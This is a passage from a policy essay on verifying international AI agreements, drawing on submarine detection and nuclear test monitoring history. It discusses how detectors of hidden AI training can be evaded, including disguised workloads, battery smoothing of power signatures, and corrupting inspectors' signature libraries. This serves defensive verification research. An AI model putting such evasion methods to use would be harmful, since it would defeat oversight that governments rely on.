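Daley also describes how fear of spying could reinforce itself. A government that worries about spying restricts access, which makes the other side less certain of compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis can make this worse, since it extracts more from the same data. Hidden sensors could interrupt the cycle if they quietly gave the worried side more confidence, but a single discovery would speed it up. The sensors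 would also do little to persuade opponents at home, most of whom would lack the clearance to know about them. Green and Long describe a similar difficulty in military war games. One organizer called secret capabilities "magic pixie dust," and participants without access have to trust that such capabilities exist and work.

### Announcing the level and hiding the locations

A monitor could try to get the benefits of both approaches by announcing how likely it is to find a cluster while keeping secret where it is looking. The IAEA does something like this at declared sites. According to Baker, it aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a theft of the most sensitive nuclear material, and its inspectors pick a random sample of containers for precise measurement. If a cheat has removed material from 5 percent of a large number of containers, and inspectors measure n of them, the chance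 of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95^n

The probability is 90 percent for 45 containers and 95 percent for 59. The operator can know these odds exactly without knowing which containers to leave alone.

In the earlier example with ten regions, the monitor would announce that it is watching three of them. The chance of detection would stay at 30 percent, but the cheat would now believe it, and would give up the plan because any chance above 20 percent deters it. The monitor would keep only the list of regions secret, and it can change that list. A cheat that learned this year's list could not use it to predict next year's, but one that learned that a type of sensor cannot detect small sites could exploit that for as long as that type is in service.

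Ground sensors would gain less from hidden coverage than satellites would. To give every site in China a 20 percent chance of detection, a monitor would need about 6,100 sensors with a range of 10 kilometers, a fifth of the number needed for full coverage. It would need twice as many if each sensor missed half the clusters within range. Either way, the monitor would still have to plant thousands of devices illegally. With satellites, analysts could announce that they will closely study one in five large industrial buildings each year, chosen in secret. If a close study always revealed a cluster, a cluster that ran for three years would have a 49 percent chance of being detected (1 − 0.8³).

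However, Green and Long point out that a state that announces a secret capability without proof will probably not be believed, while demonstrating the capability may teach the other side how to defeat it. Their later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, finds that states are more willing to reveal a capability if they could replace it and if the adversary might struggle to respond. For example, the United States released intercepted radio traffic after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. It had other ways to listen, and Soviet air defense was slow to change its procedures. But it reportedly kept quiet about a program to disrupt Soviet command systems, because the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily.

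For AI, this suggests revealing that satellites can find large clusters, since several countries and companies have such satellites and a cheater cannot easily hide 100 megawatts of cooling equipment. The smallest size that analysts can recognize should stay secret, so that nobody can build just below it. In *Article Review 145*, which reviews the later article, Holmes (2020) similarly says that a state can disclose what it is able to do while hiding the technical details of how. He adds that people who never practice with a secret system in realistic conditions tend to use it badly.

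Testing could provide the proof. Suppose a panel trusted by both sides picks 20 data centers that the monitor doesn't know about, and the monitor finds 12. The best estimate of its success rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 36 to 81 percent. Even the bottom of that range is well above the 20 percent threshold. Finding three out of five would give the same estimate, but the interval would start at 15 percent, which could encourage someone hoping to cheat. The panel would also have to include sites that someone had tried to hide, since ordinary ones are easier to find.

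Daley proposes tests of this kind, with the threats agreed in advance, the tests repeated independently, and the uncertainty published. For sensitive methods, a cleared or jointly trusted panel would release only its conclusions. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also lists "Transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among its best practices.

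### From a secret network to an open one

Nuclear test monitoring is the main alternative to SOSUS as a precedent. It also relies on passive sensors, many of them fixed, but it has been done both secretly and openly, so the two approaches can be compared.

In September 1949 an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic bomb. President Truman announced the explosion but did not describe the evidence. The Soviet news agency replied that the country was doing a lot of blasting for construction, and that the Soviet Union had had the secret of the bomb since 1947. Truman's advisers had been so doubtful that a panel of scientists had to review the results. Truman said after leaving office in 1953 that he was still not convinced. The Air Force later built a worldwide detection network, most of it secret, with seismometers, sound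 sensors and aircraft.

For intelligence purposes the network did well, but it was less useful for settling arguments. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit. Analysts estimated the size of a test from the strength of its seismic waves, using a relation of roughly this form:

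magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

The constant a depends on the rock under the test site. American analysts knew it well for Nevada, where the ground weakens seismic waves more than at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. If they set it 0.15 too low for the Soviet site, they would overestimate every yield there by a factor of 10^(0.15/0.75), or about 1.6, and a legal 100-kiloton test would look like an illegal 160-kiloton one. Academic seismologists argued that the government was making this kind of mistake, and the CIA lowered its estimates in 1986. That year an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences placed seismometers near the Soviet site, and in 1988 each government measured an explosion at the other's site. The dispute had lasted for years partly because few people could examine the official evidence.

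Project Vela had been more open from the start. The Pentagon's research agency began it in 1959, after the first test-ban talks showed how little anyone knew about telling explosions from earthquakes. One part of Vela developed satellites to detect tests in space and the atmosphere. Another paid for about 120 standard seismic stations in some 60 countries, and any scientist could get copies of their records. The stations were useful for ordinary earthquake research, which gave countries a reason to host them, and their data helped confirm the theory of plate tectonics.

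By 1962, Vela's research suggested that fewer Soviet earthquakes resembled nuclear tests than experts had thought, so the United States reduced the number of inspections it wanted. By early 1963, as Daley recounts, it was asking for seven a year and Khrushchev was offering three. They never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests. Daley argues that no instrument could have settled whether three or seven was right, because the answer depended on how much doubt each government was willing to accept. An AI agreement would need a similar decision about how likely detection has to be, which is harder to make, or defend, when most of those involved cannot know how good the monitoring is.

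Scientists kept working on verification while political negotiations were stalled. In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War. Over two decades the group ran three large trials in which dozens of countries exchanged seismic data and analyzed it together. When governments agreed on a comprehensive test ban in 1996, much of the technical design for verifying it was ready.

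The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and lists the location of each one. Six of them closely resemble SOSUS. Their hydrophones float at the depth of the deep sound channel, and cables carry the signals to shore, where they are sent to Vienna by satellite. They record sound from 1 to 100 Hz, which overlaps with the band SOSUS used to detect submarines. These six stations, with help from five seismic stations on islands and coasts, are enough to monitor most of the world's oceans because an underwater nuclear explosion is far louder than a propeller.

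The network's openness allowed governments to share its data and accept its results. Any treaty signatory can receive the raw recordings and check the analysis itself. When North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, more than 20 stations detected the event, so governments didn't have to rely on Washington's account. In November 2017, the hydrophone stations at Ascension Island and Crozet picked up an unusual sound in the South Atlantic on the day the Argentine submarine *San Juan* disappeared. The organization published the estimated position within about a week, and searchers found the wreck nearby a year later. The Navy had also used SOSUS to help locate lost submarines, but it kept that work secret.

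One weakness of an open network is that a host can switch off a station. Several Russian stations stopped sending data after a nuclear accident near the White Sea in August 2019, but everyone could see that they had stopped, which drew attention to the accident. The United States has also kept its own detection network running, as the treaty permits. National networks can identify events that deserve attention and provide a check on the public network, which supplies evidence that others will accept.

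This openness took 20 years of joint research, about a billion dollars for the stations, and agreements with some 90 host countries, and the treaty has still not entered into force. Most importantly, it required a signal that travels a long way. A seismometer in Norway can detect a nuclear test in Kazakhstan but collects almost no other information about either country, so hosting it reveals few of a government's secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the trade-off between transparency and security is mild. The trade-off would be severe for a sensor that has to stand beside a data center, even if both sides know it is there, because it would collect much more information.

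An open network for AI would therefore have to consist mostly of equipment inside declared data centers, with satellites to look for undeclared ones. Harack and colleagues expect that unilateral methods can reveal the broad outline of a country's investment in computing and power, but cannot reliably show what the computers are doing. They think governments could verify compliance with rules about data center computations within about five years, given a serious effort.

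AI developers and governments may not have two decades for joint trials. Daley suggests short rounds of testing that countries could begin separately or unofficially, before any treaty talks. IFP proposes a contest in which teams run real AI work on clusters of less than a megawatt, make mock agreements, and win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team cheated. The contest would measure the chance of detection, which outsiders could then use in the deterrence calculation. But the teams would know where each other's clusters were, so the contest would need a separate round for finding hidden ones.

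## From a detection to a finding of violation

The U.S. Navy used SOSUS contacts to decide where to search, but a contact alone didn't establish that a Soviet submarine was there. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the station on Grand Turk picked up an unusual signature, and the Navy sent a patrol aircraft to investigate. According to Rule, the crew sighted a snorkel mast and dropped a sonobuoy, which received the same sound. The analysts who made the final judgment on SOSUS contacts had seriously doubted the recordings until the aircraft's report persuaded them. A government that suspects a hidden AI cluster would also need confirmation before it could convincingly accuse anyone.

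### Contacts, delays and false alarms

Normally an evaluation center turned a station's contacts into a probability area for aircraft or ships to search. According to Howard, this process had an unavoidable delay and a relatively high rate of false alarms.

The delay mattered because the submarine kept moving. If it can travel in any direction at speed v for a time t, it could be anywhere within an area of

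π(vt)²

After three hours at 8 knots, that is about 6,200 square kilometers. At 24 knots it is nine times as much.

Howard gives no figure for the false alarms. The review of 1964 and 1965, which accepted only one of some 30 earlier contacts, suggests that nearly all the early contacts were mistakes. The Navy could tolerate this because a wasted flight used only fuel and some of the crew's time.

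Howard describes how a destroyer squadron later began to use the system in reverse as well. Its ships sent their own contacts to the shore stations, where operators checked the stations' data for the same vessel. The stations had much better processing equipment than the ships, so a ship's report could help operators find a line they had overlooked.

After a tip about one building, a verifier looking for data centers could likewise search years of stored satellite images of it. A delay of several months wouldn't enlarge the search area, because the building doesn't move, but the operator could stop a forbidden training run and erase the evidence in the meantime. The larger difference from SOSUS is that falsely accusing a government does more harm than sending an aircraft to an empty patch of sea.

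### Building a library of signatures

To recognize a submarine, an analyst needed to know what it should look like on LOFAR paper. Rule recalls that when the first station opened in 1954, almost all the Navy's recordings of Soviet diesel submarines were of surfaced boats, and none were of a boat snorkeling at long range. Surfaced boats usually ran on two propellers and had prominent engine tones, while the boats that snorkeled near Cuba ran on one propeller and their engine tones did not stand out.

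The Navy's schools made matters worse by teaching, as late as 1961, that some Soviet diesel submarines had four-stroke engines, although the boats then able to reach the western Atlantic had two-stroke ones. A cylinder fires on every turn of the shaft in a two-stroke engine and on every second turn in a four-stroke engine, so the two types produce different tones at the same shaft speed.

Rule concludes that before October 1962, nobody would have recognized a snorkeling Soviet submarine even if an array had picked one up. The lack of detections in the early years may therefore be partly due to gaps in the analysts' library of known acoustic signatures. The arrays could have been receiving submarines that the analysts dismissed as something else.

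The Cuban contacts supplied the first confirmed examples, but these looked so unlike the older recordings that they seemed anomalous. In 1963 and 1964 a station in Norway recorded more than 20 Soviet diesel submarines leaving for patrol or coming home, which showed that the Cuban signatures were normal for snorkeling boats. From then on SOSUS supplied reference recordings for itself and for the Navy's other acoustic sensors. Analysts could eventually identify a submarine's class, and sometimes the individual boat, from its tones.

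All of this depended on people who could read the paper. Experienced operators noticed faint lines and small differences that others missed, and color blindness could be an advantage. But the Navy moved sailors to new jobs after short tours, so it kept losing the operators it had trained. In 1964 the Atlantic command began asking for a separate specialty that would let them stay, and the personnel bureau took five years to create one. It created no equivalent for officers, some of whom left the Navy and continued to work on the system as civilians.

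A verifier of AI computing would start with a much better library of known examples than the Navy had, because thousands of data centers operate openly. But the Navy's recordings of surfaced submarines were also genuine, and they misled analysts because the submarines that mattered behaved differently. A program trained to recognize commercial data centers from above could likewise fail to recognize a data center that a government has disguised.

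### When almost every site is innocent

Even a good sensor produces mostly false alarms if the target is rare enough. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a verifier has 20,000 candidate sites, of which 5 are hidden clusters. The first number is realistic, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide that draw more than 0.1 MW. The sensor flags 90 percent of hidden clusters and 1 percent of other sites:

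real clusters flagged = 0.90 × 5 = 4.5

other sites flagged = 0.01 × 19,995 ≈ 200

share of flags that are right = 4.5 / 204.5 ≈ 2 percent

The sensor wrongly flags only one ordinary site in a hundred, but ordinary sites outnumber hidden clusters by about 4,000 to 1, so most flagged sites are ordinary. The verifier can improve the odds that a flagged site is a hidden cluster by checking it with a second sensor of the same quality, provided the two sensors' errors are independent.

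| Independent sensors that must agree | Hidden clusters flagged | Other sites flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 200 | 2% |
| 2 | 4.05 | 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 0.02 | 99% |

Each additional sensor also misses a tenth of the remaining clusters, so with three sensors an average of 1.4 of the five escape.

It is hard to make sensors' errors independent because the same building can mislead several sensors for the same reason. A cryptocurrency mine is full of chips that run at a steady high load, so it resembles an AI cluster to a thermal camera, a power meter and a microphone. Koopmanschap and Barten report that American officials have identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. Smelters, chip factories and paper mills also draw steady power around the clock.

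Suppose that one in ten of the 200 false flags are buildings that always trigger the second sensor too. About 22 false flags then remain after the second check instead of 2, and only 16 percent of the remaining flags are right. Both sensors can also miss a site for the same reason, as when an underground site is hidden from both ordinary and thermal cameras.

A second source helps most when it depends on something other than heat and power. Shipping records can show whether a company bought AI chips or mining machines, and a former employee may know what the building is for. In 1962, for example, the sonobuoy confirmed where the strange sound was coming from, but the sighting of the snorkel mast showed that a submarine was making it.

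### Recognizing what a cluster is doing

Once the Navy knew a submarine's class, it knew roughly what weapons the boat carried and how fast it could go. This was most of what it needed, because it wanted to track every Soviet missile submarine it could find. An AI agreement, by contrast, would probably allow large clusters for some purposes and forbid them for others. A cluster that trains a forbidden model can have the same chips, cooling and power supply as one used only for inference, which means running finished models for users.

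Research on distinguishing such workloads began with operators who were not trying to hide anything. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes classifiers that used a collection of more than 3,000 workloads to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered the harder case of a state trying to deceive the verifier. They thought classifying workloads by power use would probably be difficult, but might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code and could record labeled examples.

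Training has a recognizable rhythm in its power use. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites cloud measurements in which chips reached peak power together during training, leaving the servers with only about 3 percent spare power capacity, compared with about 21 percent for inference. In 2026 several researchers tested whether a detector could still recognize training that the operator had disguised.

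*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a detector that uses nine readings NVIDIA chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari alternated between inventing ways to disguise training and improving the detector. The detector averaged 92 percent accuracy on types of disguise it had not seen before. But the readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a verifier could rely on them only if the chip had secure hardware to prevent falsification.

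A sensor outside the chip avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 chip. They found that training was easiest to recognize when the chip updated the model's parameters, because the chip's power use dropped briefly. Disguising the training slowed it by between 28 and 69 percent.

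Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, moved the sensor farther out, to a single meter for the whole data center. Their method comes partly from passive sonar. It divides the power recording into 16-second frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. Then it looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

score = (total strength along the path − total size of the frequency jumps) / number of frames

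A training run repeats its cycle about once a second, but the pace drifts. The penalty for jumps lets the path follow a line that drifts slowly, while random fluctuations rarely produce a high score. A LOFAR operator did much the same by eye, following a submarine's line as it bent when the submarine changed speed.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a signature library for one H200. Inspectors would record the operator's declared work, and the detector would flag anything that looked different, so it needs no examples of cheating.

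| Study | Place of the sensor | Data | Main result | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside the chip | 1,404 runs on 9 chip types | 98.2% accuracy, 3.1% false alarms | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cable of one chip | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power supply of the data center | Simulated | At least 96% of training detected, 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute recordings detected, but 87% of runs within a day |
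| Kimpson | Power cable of one chip | 23.4 hours of recordings | All 188 hidden training episodes detected | At least 99.9% of five-second recordings flagged |

These results are better than Scher and Thiergart expected, and they suggest that hiding is difficult and takes a lot of extra computing. In the data center simulation, the most effective disguise still failed most of the time over a full day, and in a small training experiment it required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. But the simulation's model of inference has not been checked against real measurements, and the two probe studies each used a single chip. A government might also find better disguises than researchers have tried. Batteries that smooth the power supply could hide the rhythm from a meter outside them, although Kimpson and colleagues point out that a verifier could put the meter between the batteries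 and the chips.

Ordinary work can also trigger the detectors. Processing a large batch of requests can repeat the same cycle for hours, and one NVIDIA chip's power controller produces a slow oscillation. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is too few to establish the rate.

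His experiments also show how a bad library can fail. When he left out recordings of the idle chip, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time, so inspectors would quickly notice the mistake. When the operator ran training while inspectors were recording, the detector could learn to treat training as normal. It then missed hidden training without raising any alarms that would reveal the problem. Before 1962, the Navy's library also failed without any obvious sign.

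Inspectors can check for such a failure by running a known training workload. In one test, a working detector flagged all of the training, while a faulty one flagged only 0.17 percent. But Kimpson found that this check would not expose every corrupted library. Similarly, the Navy had tracked its own submarines but had not learned from them what a snorkeling Soviet submarine sounded like.

Even a perfect classifier could only establish that a cluster was training a model, which might be legal. Under the earlier assumptions, 10,000 H100-equivalents take 29 days to perform 10^25 operations. If the legal limit is 10^25 operations, a monitor on day 20 could not distinguish a run that will stop lawfully on day 28 from one that will exceed the limit by continuing to day 30. A rule that requires safety tests before a model's release is even harder to check this way, because power use doesn't show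 whether anyone did the tests.

The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two are becoming more alike, and that models can increasingly gain capability by using more computing to answer a question. An agreement that restricted only training would then miss some of the computing that makes models more capable.

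An agreement could avoid part of this problem by requiring governments to declare every large cluster. An undeclared cluster would then be a violation whatever it was computing, and inspectors would only have to show that the chips were there.

### Sending inspectors

The closest equivalent to the patrol aircraft is a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspect site at the demand of another party to the agreement. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such visits. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace verification technology that isn't ready yet. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras with existing equipment.

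The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997. The inspected state can't refuse, though it may cover equipment and restrict access to protect unrelated secrets. It has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site, but they can watch the exits while they wait. In that time, a data center's operator could erase every file but couldn't remove 160 tonnes of servers unnoticed. But as of the mid-2020s, no member had demanded a challenge inspection.

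If an agreement limits the number of visits, the verifier needs good leads. In the illustrative example, one sensor flags 204 sites. A verifier allowed seven visits a year, the number the United States wanted in the 1963 test-ban talks, would have only about a 14 percent chance of reaching a hidden cluster if it chose among those sites at random. A second independent sensor narrows the list to six sites, and the verifier could visit them all.

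A visit can also clear an innocent government. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. North Korea agreed to a visit as the United States was increasing food aid to the country, and in May 1999 an American team found empty tunnels. The team could not determine what North Korea had planned to put there, but the visit ended the immediate dispute.

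At a data center with declared chips, inspectors could also use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator keeps a record of what its chips did, and the verifier checks samples of it and calculates how much computing remains unexplained:

unexplained operations = unexplained chip-hours × 3,600 × r × u

In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the records explain 95 percent of them, the other 360,000 are enough for about 5 × 10^23 operations at the speed the cluster sustains. The lowest proposed limit on a whole training run is 10^24 operations, so one month's unexplained chip-hours are too few to hide a forbidden run of that kind, but two months' would be enough. The same proposal limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 operations, and one month's unexplained chip-hours could hide about five times that amount.

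### Tracing chips and talking to people

A chip register can provide evidence that heat and power measurements can't. If inspectors find chips whose serial numbers are missing from the register, the operator can't explain them away by claiming the site is a cryptocurrency mine. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because a developer can spread training across several sites and partly because only a few companies make advanced chips.

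A register that began today would miss many existing AI chips, which would have to be found in other ways. Koopmanschap and Barten report that about 1.1 million of the 4.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI had not traced to an owning company were in China. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

People who work on a project can supply both the first lead and the confirmation. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group publicly identified a secret nuclear site at Natanz, and international inspectors who went there the following February saw centrifuges for enriching uranium. Whether the group learned of the site from its own sources or from a foreign intelligence agency is still disputed, but the inspectors could confirm what was there without knowing the answer.

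Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programs and interviews among their six layers of verification, and consider both simple enough to begin with little preparation. It is unclear how well either would work. A whistleblower program depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie. An insider's report also needs checking, since the person may be mistaken or have a grudge against the employer.

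### If the host refuses

If a host refuses an inspection, the verifier cannot confirm the violation directly. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat the refusal as a violation of its procedures, and that other states may presume the host is hiding something, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption is stronger when the earlier evidence was good and when innocent governments rarely refuse inspections.

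Suppose that a host with a hidden cluster refuses 90 percent of the time, and an innocent one refuses 20 percent of the time to protect military or commercial secrets. Then

odds of a hidden cluster after refusal = odds before × 0.90 / 0.20

For a site flagged by one sensor in the earlier example, a refusal to allow inspection raises the probability of a hidden cluster from 2 percent to only 9 percent. For a site flagged by two independent sensors, it raises the probability from 67 to 90 percent. If inspectors protected secrets well enough that innocent hosts refused only 5 percent of the time, a refusal would raise these probabilities to 29 and 97 percent. Iraq obstructed inspectors after it had suspended its weapons programs, which shows that innocent hosts can resist inspection too.

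North Korea refused an inspection after a stronger warning. In 1992 inspectors' measurements suggested that it had produced plutonium more often than it had declared, and American satellite images showed two sites that appeared to contain the waste. When the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access in February 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found that North Korea had violated its inspection agreement and referred the case to the United Nations Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze the reactor that produced the plutonium and postponed the inspection of the two sites. The deal collapsed in 2002 before inspectors had seen them, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.
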